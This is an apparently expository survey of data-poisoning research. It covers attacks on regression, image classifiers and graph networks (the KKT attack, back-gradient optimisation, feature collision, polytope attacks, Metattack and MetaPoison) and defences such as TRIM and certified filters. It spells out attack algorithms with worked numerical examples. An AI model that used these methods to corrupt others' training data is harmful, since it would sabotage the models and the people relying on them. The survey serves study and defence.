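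Conjugate gradients, an old method for solving linear systems, finds v by improving a guess step by step. Each step needs only the product of H with some vector u. That product is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction u. Software can compute it exactly in about the time it takes to compute a few ordinary gradients, without storing H. In exact arithmetic the method finishes in at most d steps, but an attacker who needs only an approximation can stop much earlier.

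Computing v approximately raises the question of how far errors in v, and in the trained parameters, spoil the search. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, analyse a procedure that estimates both from small random batches of data and improves v by repeated small corrections:

v ← v − η (H v − ∂A/∂w)

In the line example, with a step size η of 0.1, each correction removes 90 per cent of the remaining error. Grazzi and colleagues prove that the whole search approaches a stationary point even if the attacker restarts the victim's training from scratch after every move. In their data poisoning experiment, continuing from the previous solution could help, but restarting remained competitive. The proof requires training to be a contraction, meaning each step brings any two parameter settings closer together. Gradient descent on a strongly convex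 loss has this property, but training a neural network generally doesn't.

### Poisoning regression

Until 2018, attackers using these methods had mostly targeted classifiers. *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, studied models that predict quantities. Labels for these models can take any value in a range, so the attacker can optimise the label too. In the line example, the derivative dw/dy is x divided by the Hessian, so it is 2/9 at x = 2. If the attacker could choose any x up to 3 and any label down to −3, the best point would be (3, −3), which gives a slope of −0.29. With the label fixed at −2 and the same limit on x, the lowest possible slope is −0.07.

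They used three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans made through the Lending Club website, and sale prices of 1,460 houses. They took 1,400 records from each, split them equally into training, validation and test data, and scaled all values to between 0 and 1. The baseline was the attack by Xiao and colleagues, adapted to regression. They then varied the starting labels, the variables to optimise and the data on which the attacker measured damage. The table gives the mean squared test error of LASSO at a poisoning ratio of 20 per cent.

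| Starting label | Optimised | Attacker's objective measured on | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted (1 − y) | Features | Training data | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Inverted, rounded to 0 or 1 | Features | Training data | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| Inverted | Features and label | Training data | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Inverted, rounded to 0 or 1 | Features and label | Training data | 0.172 | 0.032 |
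| Inverted | Features and label | Validation data | 0.369 | not given |
| Inverted, rounded to 0 or 1 | Features and label | Validation data | not given | 0.038 |

The best attack on the house data did 6.8 times as much damage as the baseline. *Manipulating Machine Learning* attributes much of this to optimising the label together with the features, but these figures don't isolate that effect. When the attacker measured damage on the training data, optimising the label as well made almost no difference to the house results. Starting from an extreme label tripled the error even when the label was not optimised. The largest increase came when the attacker switched to measuring damage on validation data, but no run in the comparison did this while optimising the features alone. The switch probably mattered because the model had 275 features and fewer than 500 training houses, so it could fit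 those houses well and still predict badly for others.

An error of 0.369 is very large. A model that always answered 0.5 could not exceed 0.25, because no true value is more than 0.5 away. Anyone who tested the poisoned house model on reliable data would see the problem at once. The loan results were much milder. The researchers suggest this is because the loan data don't follow a straight line closely, so the clean points are already scattered and a poison point stands out less.

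In the medical example, poisoning at a ratio of 20 per cent changed LASSO's recommended warfarin dose by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth of them. (The paper's summary calls the first figure an average, but its table gives quantiles.) At a ratio of 8 per cent, the dose still changed by at least 75 per cent for half of the patients.

The optimised attack was usually the strongest, but sometimes only by a small margin. A faster statistical attack drew random points resembling the training data, pushed their features to the ends of their ranges and gave them extreme labels. It matched the optimised attack on ridge regression for two of the datasets and beat it by 11 per cent for LASSO on the loan data. The optimised attack can stop at a local maximum, so a simple heuristic will sometimes beat it. On the house data, the statistical attack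 took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took between five and seven minutes.

### Training on the points that fit

The same researchers proposed a defence called TRIM, which looks for poison points during training. If the victim expects n clean points, TRIM first fits the model to n points chosen at random. It then keeps the n points in the whole dataset that the model fits best, refits the model to them, and repeats these steps until the loss stops changing. Poison points that would change the model a lot tend to fit badly, so TRIM drops them. Any that remain lie close to the model, so they do little harm.

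TRIM always stops, but it can end up keeping the wrong points. In the line example with the flipped copy (2,−2) and n = 2, if TRIM starts with the two clean points, it finds the slope 1 and keeps them. If it starts with (1,1) and (2,−2), the slope is −0.6, and the errors are 1.6 for (1,1), 0.8 for the poison point and 3.2 for the genuine point (2,2). TRIM then discards the genuine point and stops. The total squared error of the points it kept is 3.2, compared with zero for the two clean points. A victim who ran TRIM from several starts could therefore recognise the better solution by its lower error.

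The theoretical guarantee avoids this problem by assuming the best possible choice of points. Let α be the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points. There is then some subset, containing a share 1 − α of the clean points, on which the best solution's mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. For α = 20 per cent, the factor is 1.25. The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the poison points, but it doesn't cover the remaining clean points, and no known efficient algorithm is sure to find the best solution.

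In most of the tests, TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of the clean model's. Methods from robust statistics did much worse. On the house data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60, and using Huber regression, which limits the influence of badly fitting points, raised the error by a further factor of 3.3. Such methods are designed for outliers that arise by accident, but these poison points resembled ordinary data and all pulled the model in the same direction.

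TRIM had been tested against attackers who did not try to evade it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, the attacker maximises damage while minimising a measure of how detectable the poison points are. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker uses more of them. The paper argues that using more points is realistic when data come from many identical sensors, because they all share the same weakness. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. TRIM and the other defences tested failed against these attacks, and some made the model worse than having no defence. Most of them also require the fraction of poison points, which a real victim would have to guess.

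The paper's defence, BayesClean, does not need this number. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates each prediction's value and uncertainty, and rejects points based on where they fall relative to that uncertainty. According to the paper, BayesClean improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and uses a significant number of poison points.

### Filters and the limits they set

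Many defenders filter the data before training, for example by discarding points that lie too far from the centre of their class. Poison points can still pass the filter, but only if they lie within the region it permits. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how much harm any attacker could do with points in that region.

Because losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean points cannot exceed its loss on the clean and poisoned points together. Training minimises this total, so it is no larger than the total for any other model. The defender can therefore pick any model and add its loss on the clean data to the worst loss that the permitted poison points could cause it. The sum is an upper limit on the trained model's clean loss under any permitted attack.

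In the line example, the model w = 0 always predicts zero. Its squared error is 5 on the clean points and 4 on a poison point labelled −2, wherever that point lies. No single point with this label can therefore raise the error on the clean points above 9. The true maximum is 6.85, so this limit is somewhat loose, but finding it required no search over poison points. Searching for the model that gives the lowest limit is much easier than solving the bilevel problem, and it also produces a candidate attack.

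Costa and colleagues point out that this limit extends to test error only if the training and test losses are close and the filter does not discard clean points that matter. Under these assumptions, Steinhardt and colleagues found that simple filtering protected two image datasets well. On IMDB film reviews, however, their attack raised the test error from 12 to 23 per cent by adding only 3 poison points for every 100 clean ones.

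In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang made the filters' rules constraints on the poison points in the attacker's optimization problem. They also placed the points close together, because many filters look for isolated ones. Adding poison points equal to 3 per cent of the clean ones raised the error of an email spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters failed against them.

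They solved the constrained problem approximately in three ways. One used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training point on the model. Another used the upper-limit argument above. In the third, called the KKT attack, they first chose a harmful set of parameters and then searched for poison points that would make training converge to those parameters.

The line example shows how the KKT attack works. For training to stop at slope w, the pull of the poison point must balance that of the clean points:

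x(wx + 2) = 5(1 − w)

If the attacker chooses w = 0, the equation gives x = 2.5 immediately, but it has no solution for w = −0.5 because no position of the poison point produces that slope. The attack is therefore quick, but its success depends on choosing parameters that are both harmful and attainable. Costa and colleagues note that the attack enforces the stationarity condition only approximately and does not search all parameters for the most harmful ones.

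Their own work on logistic regression is an attempt to do that search exactly. Mei and Zhu differentiate the stationarity condition and follow the gradient, whereas Costa and colleagues keep the condition as a constraint and give the whole problem to a global solver. The difficulty is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a logistic regression score θ into a probability α. It makes the constraint non-convex. They use the function

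log(1 + e^θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ

which is never negative and equals zero only when α is the sigmoid of θ. Requiring it to be at most zero therefore has the same effect as the sigmoid. A further change of variables makes the stationarity condition linear. The result limits the actual loss on the clean training data for a fixed number of whole poison points, whereas the limit of Steinhardt and colleagues adds in the loss on the poison points themselves. On the other hand, it does not yet cover a victim who filters the data.

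### When the victim adjusts the penalty

Most of these attacks assume that the victim keeps the penalty strength λ fixed whatever the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this assumption makes models look more fragile than they are, because a careful victim chooses λ using validation data and so would choose a different value after an attack.

Suppose the victim in the line example adds a penalty of ½λw². The slope becomes

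w = (5 − 2x) / (5 + x² + λ)

With the most harmful poison point, at x ≈ 5.85, and no penalty, the slope is −0.17 and the error is 6.85. A larger λ moves the slope toward zero and lowers the error toward 5. If the victim tunes λ by checking the model against the clean points, no single point with label −2 can push the error above 5. This protection is limited, since a model with slope zero ignores its input. Against the flipped copy at x = 2, where the slope is still positive, a penalty would only increase the error.

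Carnerero-Cano and colleagues model poisoning as a contest in which the attacker moves the poison points to raise the validation loss and the victim adjusts the regularization strength λ to lower it. Both use hypergradients to choose their moves. In their experiments on classifiers with a squared penalty, λ grew as the attacker added more poison points, and the damage was smaller than with a fixed λ. They present this result as a correction to Xiao and colleagues, who kept λ constant. The result applies only to victims who have some validation data they know is clean, though a small amount may be enough.

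### Why some datasets resist

The reported damage also depends on the dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared four leading attacks, including the three developed by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression. Each attack added poison points equal in number to 3 per cent of the clean ones. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. For SVMs, the most damaging attack raised test error by less than 4 percentage points on telling 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s in MNIST, by about 9 on pictures of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron emails.

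The small increase on MNIST suggests that the 2012 attack on the same digits looked strong partly because its training sets were tiny. Suya and colleagues criticise some earlier evaluations for using such reduced versions of the dataset. They criticise others, including those of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, for producing invalid poison points.

If every known attack fails on a dataset, either the dataset is robust or nobody has found an effective attack. To help tell which, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for a simple case, in which the data has one feature and each class follows a bell curve, and then derived upper limits on the damage for more general data. The possible damage depends on the distance between the classes, the spread within each class, and the size of the region in which the attacker may place points, all measured along the direction of the model's weight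 vector.

If the classes are compact and far apart, the boundary can move a long way before it misclassifies anything. A poison point's influence on the weights is proportional to its distance along the weight vector, so a few points can have little influence if the permitted region extends only slightly beyond the clean data.

The clean model's error does not reliably indicate these properties. Suya and colleagues made the Enron task easier by removing the 3 per cent of emails closest to the clean SVM's boundary, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points. They also caution that an increase of a few points may matter in a security system whose error was close to zero. Their theory largely explains the differences between datasets, and it suggests that linear models can be made harder to poison by choosing features that separate the classes more widely or by using filters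 that shrink the permitted region.

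## 2017 to 2019: differentiating through training and the first attacks on neural networks

Before 2017, attackers had used hypergradients to poison SVMs and linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The weights are the network's parameters and can number in the millions. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked neural networks by differentiating through the steps of training. Other researchers avoided most of the training by attacking networks in which the victim retrains only the last layer.

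### Why the implicit formula fails for networks

The implicit formula assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Network training rarely gets there, because victims usually stop after a set number of steps or when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Suppose the victim in the line example starts from w = 0, with the poison point at x = 2, and takes one gradient step of size 0.1, which brings the slope to 0.1. At that slope the implicit formula gives dw/dx as about −0.27, but the true value after one step is −0.2. Training a large network precisely enough for the formula to hold may take too much computation, as Muñoz-González and colleagues point out, and the attacker would have to retrain it each time the poison point moved.

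The Hessian is also a problem. Conjugate gradients avoid storing this huge matrix, but they can't help if it has no inverse. This can happen even in a tiny network such as y = uvx, with parameters u and v. Only the product uv affects the predictions, so u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ give the same model. With the clean points (1,1) and (2,2), the loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. The Hessian has no inverse anywhere on this curve, and the data alone don't determine where on it training will stop.

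### Unrolling the training steps

Unrolling requires neither an optimum nor an inverse. The attacker chooses a number of steps, T, and treats the parameters after T steps as a function of the poison point. With step size η, one step of gradient descent is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∂L/∂w

where the gradient depends on both w_t and the poison point's feature x. Differentiating with respect to x gives

dw_{t+1}/dx = (1 − ηH) dw_t/dx − η ∂²L/∂w∂x

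The first term carries forward the poison point's effect on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current one. In the line example at x = 2, H is 9 and the mixed derivative is 4w + 2. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the values are:

| Steps taken | Slope w | dw/dx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| At the optimum | 0.111 | −0.27 |

Two steps are almost enough here because each removes 90 per cent of the remaining error in w. In a neural network, the loss is nearly flat in some directions and training moves slowly along them, so a short run can miss much of a poison point's eventual effect. The unrolled derivative is exact only for a victim whose training starts from the same parameters and takes the same T steps.

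### Going backwards through training

Carrying the derivatives forward requires one number for every combination of parameter and feature. For a network with 450,000 parameters and images of 784 pixels, that is about 350 million numbers at each step. The attacker can get the same hypergradient with much less computation by working backwards from the last step, which is also how software computes a network's ordinary gradient.

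In the line example, the attacker's objective is 5(1 − w)². After two steps its derivative with respect to the slope is −8.9, and the backward pass goes as follows:

1. In the second step, the poison point's direct effect on the slope was −0.1 × 2.4 = −0.24. This contributes −8.9 × −0.24, or 2.14, to the hypergradient.
2. A change in the slope before the second step becomes a tenth as large after it, so the derivative with respect to the earlier slope is −0.89.
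3. In the first step, the direct effect was −0.2, which contributes another 0.18.

The total is 2.31, compared with 2.41 at the optimum. For an image, a single backward pass gives the hypergradient for every pixel.

The backward pass uses the parameters from every step of training, in reverse order. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters take up a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times. Storing every version would take tens of terabytes. The paper proposes rebuilding the earlier parameters during the backward pass by undoing each update.

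They wanted to tune hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the step size. But the same calculation works for anything that affects training, including the data. In one demonstration, they started with ten blank images labelled 0 to 9 and optimised the pixels so that a model trained on them would recognise handwritten digits. A poisoning attacker makes the same calculation but changes the pixels to raise the loss instead of lowering it.

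Training is hard to reverse because it discards information about the starting point. In the line example, a victim that starts from 0 reaches 0.11 after two steps, and one that starts from 0.2 reaches 0.112. The gap between them shrinks a hundredfold, so working backward magnifies any rounding error by the same factor. Maclaurin and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which moves the parameters by a running average of recent gradients. Subtracting the last move recovers the previous parameters, but each step scales the average down and loses digits to rounding. They stored only the lost digits, which at a typical momentum setting takes about 200 times less memory than storing the whole path.

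Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this idea to poisoning under the name back-gradient optimisation. The attacker trains the model for T steps, goes backwards through them to get the hypergradient, uses it to move the poison point, and repeats. The backward pass takes time proportional to T, as training does.

Their printed algorithm reverses plain gradient descent only approximately, because it adds back the gradient at the current parameters, whereas the original step subtracted the gradient at the previous ones. In the line example, it rebuilds the slope after the first step as 0.109 instead of 0.1. The resulting hypergradient is 2.39, which happens to be closer to the value at the optimum than the result of exact unrolling. The memory saving also matters less for small models, since storing a thousand versions of 450,000 parameters takes less than two gigabytes.

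### Spam, ransomware and digits

The first experiments used two security datasets. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The Ransomware dataset contains 530 malicious programs and 549 harmless ones, each described by 400 yes-or-no features of its behaviour. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained on squared error) and a network with a single hidden layer of ten units. They used 100 examples for training and 400 for validation, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The attacker had perfect knowledge and unrolled 80 to 200 steps, depending on the model.

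At a poisoning ratio of 15 per cent, test error on Spambase rose to as much as 30 per cent for the linear models and 25 per cent for the network. On Ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. The method therefore works on a neural network, but this one was very small and had very little training data.

Another experiment tested transfer, with an attacker who knew the training data but crafted the points on a different type of model from the one under attack. Points crafted on one linear model did about as much damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the neural network. Points crafted on the network did much less damage to the linear models.

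The next experiments used all ten MNIST digits, with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images. With up to 60 poison points, less than 6 per cent of the training data, the attack nearly doubled the test error. It did much more damage than the same number of images with randomly flipped labels. As in the 2012 tests, however, the comparison did not include the most harmful flips.

In another test, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s and did not care about the other digits. Each poison point began as a copy of a training 3 or 8 with the other digit's label. With 40 poison points, a poisoning ratio below 4 per cent, the error on 8s rose from about 20 to 50 per cent, and most of the added errors were 8s classified as 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly as a side effect.

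### The weak result on a deeper network

Finally, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. This type of network applies the same small filters across the whole image. They claimed the attack was the first to poison a deep network end to end, meaning that the calculation accounted for changes in every layer. The task was to tell apart the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and ten poison points.

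The attack raised the network's error slightly but not significantly, and random label flips had no substantial effect either. Under the same conditions, optimised points raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 per cent, whereas random flips raised it only to 2.1 per cent. The points crafted on logistic regression had no effect on the network.

This result left the impression that deep networks resist poisoning, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one network, an easy task and a poisoning ratio below 1 per cent. Muñoz-González and colleagues called it a proof of concept and said that a systematic study remained to be done. They noted that the poisoned images looked the same as the originals and compared this to the invisible changes that fool networks at test time. But these images also did about as little damage to logistic regression as random label flips did, so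 the search may not have changed them enough to do more.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took the opposite view and wrote that deep networks had failed catastrophically in the few existing studies. But the only figure they gave was the 11-point loss of accuracy that Steinhardt and colleagues had reported for film reviews, in an attack on a linear classifier.

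### Networks with fixed features

Many victims use transfer learning. They take a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, freeze all its layers except the last, and train the last layer on their own data. (This is unrelated to the transfer of poison points between models.) The frozen layers form a feature extractor, φ, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The last layer is a linear classifier on those numbers, usually a logistic regression, so the implicit formula applies again.

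Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked such a network using an old tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters θ would respond if one training point z counted slightly more in the loss. If ε is the extra weight,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing a point sets its weight to zero, so the formula also estimates the effect of removal without retraining. The estimate is good when each point has little influence. It is poor in the line example because the flipped copy (2,−2) is one of only three points. The formula predicts that removing the copy would raise the slope from 0.11 to 0.60, but the slope actually returns to 1.

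Koh and Liang differentiated the influence with respect to a training image's pixels to find out how changing the image affects a test prediction. They acknowledge that the result is the implicit hypergradient used in the attacks on SVMs and linear models. They also tried influence functions on a convolutional network whose training had not converged, adding a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. The predicted effects of removing training points had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects. The formula can therefore be useful on networks even when its assumptions fail, although this network had only 2,616 parameters.

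Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier, with every layer frozen except the last. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they repeatedly altered a training image in the direction that raised the loss on that test image, retraining the last layer each time. Altering one training image changed the prediction for 57 per cent of the test images. Altering two changed it for 77 per cent, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

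These were clean-label attacks, and the changes were invisible. Koh and Liang required each altered image to round to the same 8-bit brightness values as the original. That makes the result striking but limits its use, because saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the attack.

The changes were tiny in pixels but large in the extracted features, about the average distance from a training image to the centre of its class. Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might detect the altered images by their features, and later researchers built filters on this principle. Koh and Liang also expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

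### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues found a simpler attack on the same kind of victim. The attacker chooses a target t, such as a particular photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly assign to it, such as a dog. The poison point p is the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the poison point close to the target in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the base image, and the constant β sets the balance between them. A human labels the result a dog. During training, the decision boundary has to rotate to put this "dog" on the correct side, and the target ends up on that side too because its features are almost the same.

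This objective does not include training, so the attacker needs only the feature extractor and ordinary gradients, not a hypergradient or even the victim's training data. But the attacker computes the poison without checking whether the trained model will make the desired mistake.

A collision is possible because some small changes to an image have a large effect on its features. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the network computes a single feature, x₁ + 10x₂. The base is (0, 0) and the target is (10, 0), so their features are 0 and 10. The image (0.1, 0.99) has the same feature as the target, although it is about ten times closer to the base.

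On the dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poison image each time. The model misclassified every target, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent, while accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They compared their 100 per cent success rate with the 57 per cent that Koh and Liang achieved by altering one image, though Koh and Liang made much smaller changes. Shafahi and colleagues' attack still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255.

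The task favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The penalty on pixel changes does not ensure that the poison looks clean. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a cat that the original method made unrecognisable. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) recommends a fixed limit on the change to each pixel instead of a penalty.

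### Surrounding the target

If the victim uses a different feature extractor, the poison point and the target may no longer collide. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore used several poison points to surround the target in feature space. In their convex polytope attack, the target's features are a weighted average of the poison points' features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Any linear classifier that gives all the poison points one label must then give the target the same label. With five altered ships among 500 training images, the attack made victims classify a chosen frog as a ship about half the time or more in most cases, while feature collision never exceeded half. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the target tended to lie near the edge of the surrounded region,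 where a small difference between the surrogate and the victim could put it outside. They made all the weights equal, which holds the target near the centre. This raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average and cut the time per attack from 1,002 minutes to 88. But when the surrogate models had trained on none of the victim's images, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

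### When the victim relearns the features

All these attacks become much harder if the victim retrains the earlier layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. They added a frog image whose features closely matched those of a target airplane, then retrained every layer. The early layers changed so that the poison image's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved.

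In the two-pixel example, the collision depends on a flaw in the features, the large weight of 10 on the second pixel. Training on the poison point with its dog label corrects this flaw by pushing the weight down. If the weight falls to 1, the poison point's feature drops from 10 to 1.09, close to the base at 0, while the target's stays at 10.

To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it. At 30 per cent opacity, the base in the two-pixel example becomes (3,0), and correcting the second pixel's weight no longer completely separates the base from the target. They also used about 50 poison images made from different bases, so that the network would have to separate all of them from the target at once. With both changes, the victim network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. For airplanes, the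 rate was 53 per cent with random targets and 70 per cent when the attacker chose airplanes that the clean model classified with the least confidence. Removing the optimisation, the variety of bases or the blending made the attack unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues found that the polytope attacks also had this weakness. Surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked when the victim retrained all the layers, because the guarantee applies to a linear classifier on fixed features and retraining changed the features. Surrounding the target in the features of several layers raised the success rate above 60 per cent against victims with the same architecture as one of the surrogates. The success rate remained low against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differed most from those of the surrogates.

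Even these victims only fine-tuned pretrained networks, so their features changed much less than they would in training from scratch. The attacks' success also depended on how the victim trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced success rates of 92 per cent for feature collision and 88 per cent for the convex polytope in settings close to the original ones. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as is routine, the rates fell to 51 and 19 per cent.

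Aghakhani and colleagues report that in the same group's tests on networks trained from random starting weights, the collision and polytope attacks succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The bullseye attack reached 44 per cent on TinyImageNet, which has more classes, so training from scratch does not always protect the victim network. To attack such networks more reliably, other researchers returned to unrolling, but they unrolled only a few steps at a time and used many surrogate models.

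## 2019 to 2020: meta-learning attacks

Meta-learning optimises something that ordinary training leaves fixed, such as a network's starting weights or its step size, so that training works better. To improve the starting weights, for example, a meta-learner trains from them for a few steps, measures the loss on held-out data, and backpropagates that loss through those steps to update the starting weights. Researchers often use this to find starting weights that let a network learn a new task from a handful of examples.

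A poisoning attacker can make the same calculation but adjust the training data instead of the starting weights. In the line example, with the poison point at x = 2 and two steps of size 0.1 from a starting slope w₀, the slope ends at 0.11 + 0.01w₀. A meta-learner would use the derivative of this final slope with respect to w₀, which is 0.01, while an attacker would use the derivative with respect to x, which is −0.26 for w₀ = 0, as in the earlier table. The attacker also changes the objective, either raising the held-out loss or lowering the loss on a chosen input with a wrong label.

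Back-gradient optimisation already had this form in 2017, but it did little harm to a deep network. Over the next three years, researchers used meta-learning to poison networks that classify graph nodes, and then image classifiers trained from scratch.

### Metattack: changing the edges of a graph

Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) introduced an attack now usually called Metattack. One of its datasets, Cora-ML, is a citation graph whose nodes are 2,810 papers and whose edges are 7,981 citations. The victim model is given the topics of 10 per cent of the papers and has to predict the rest. A graph neural network does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, which helps because papers tend to cite others on the same topic.

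The attack is indiscriminate: the attacker adds and removes edges to lower accuracy on the unlabelled nodes. The budget is a share of the graph's original edges rather than a number of poison points. The attacker sees the whole graph and the known labels but not the victim's model, so they choose the changes using a surrogate, a simplified two-layer graph network. They don't know the other nodes' labels either, so in the main version of the attack they train a model on the clean graph and treat its predictions as correct.

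To choose an edge, the attacker trains the surrogate for 100 steps and backpropagates through all of them to get the derivative of the final loss with respect to every possible edge. In Cora-ML, that means nearly four million pairs of nodes. To compute these derivatives, the attacker treats each edge as a continuous value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The attacker favours adding absent edges with large positive derivatives and removing present edges with large negative ones. It makes the one change with the largest predicted effect, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats. Changing 5 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML takes about 400 rounds.

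The predictions can be wrong because the derivative describes the effect of a slight change to an edge, while the attacker has to add or remove an entire edge. Retraining after every change limits how far these errors accumulate. The attacker must also leave every node with at least one edge, and must keep the distribution of edges per node almost the same so that the changes are hard to notice.

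The table gives the test error, in per cent, of a standard graph network trained on the altered graph. Citeseer is another citation graph, and PolBlogs is a two-class graph of links between political blogs.

| Changes to the graph | Share of edges | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random, guided by the true classes | 5% | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
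| Gradient that ignores training | 5% | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack | 1% | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| Metattack | 5% | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack | 10% | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The random baseline is a fair comparison. It removes edges within classes and adds edges between them, using the true labels of all the nodes, which Metattack does not have. About 71 per cent of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML also added edges between classes, so the attack must be adding particularly harmful ones. Zügner and Günnemann looked for what these edges had in common and found no clear pattern.

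The gradient that ignores training keeps the trained weights fixed and counts only an edge's direct effect on the predictions. In the line example this gradient would be zero, since the poison point affects the error on the clean points only through the slope. On the graphs it was nearly useless, which is good evidence that the hypergradient is worth computing. Another test supports this conclusion. When the researchers altered a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, a network trained on the clean graph was 83 per cent accurate on the altered one, down from 85. A network trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even on the clean graph.

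On Citeseer, altering 5 per cent of the edges made the graph networks less accurate than a logistic regression that ignored the edges. Altering 1 per cent had very little effect on either citation graph, Citeseer or Cora-ML. The attack was also weaker when the attacker saw less of the graph. An attacker who saw only 30 per cent of the nodes and changed 10 per cent of the edges raised the error from 16.6 to 21.2 per cent on Cora-ML, and only from 28.5 to 28.7 per cent on Citeseer.

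The attack transferred inconsistently to DeepWalk, a very different kind of model that learns about nodes from random walks along the edges and ignores node features. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, a classifier built on DeepWalk had an error of 59 per cent on PolBlogs, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer the same attack had no effect, although the random changes raised the error from 34.8 to 39.1 per cent.

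Going backwards through 100 steps requires storing the weights at every step, as well as a derivative for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes. Unrolling more steps did not reliably strengthen the attack, even for this small surrogate. When they unrolled only ten steps instead of 100, the error rose to 29.7 per cent on Cora-ML but fell from 22.5 to 17.4 per cent on PolBlogs.

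### MetaPoison: the goal and the limits

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, used an even shorter calculation for a targeted, clean-label attack on image classifiers. In their main example, the attacker slightly alters some of the dog images in the training set so that the trained network classifies one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. Feature collision had the same goal but needs a feature extractor that stays nearly fixed. Huang and colleagues wanted an attack that works when the victim trains every layer from random starting weights.

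The attacker can add or subtract up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel, and can also recolour the image by replacing each colour with a nearby one wherever it appears. A separate limit keeps the colour shifts small. After every step of the search, the attacker moves any value that has crossed a limit back to that limit. Because the two changes add up, a pixel can end up more than 8 levels from its original value, which makes this attacker somewhat stronger than one with only the usual limit of 8.

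The attacker's loss is negative when the network assigns the target to the desired class and positive when it doesn't. An attack counts as a success only if the network assigns the target to that class, so a bird misclassified as a frog is a failure if the attacker wanted a different class.

### The algorithm

At the centre of the method is a short unrolled calculation. Write θ₀ for the current weights of a surrogate network, D for the unaltered training images, P for the poison images, t for the target, and α and β for the step sizes. The attacker computes

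θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇L(D ∪ P, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇L(D ∪ P, θ₁)

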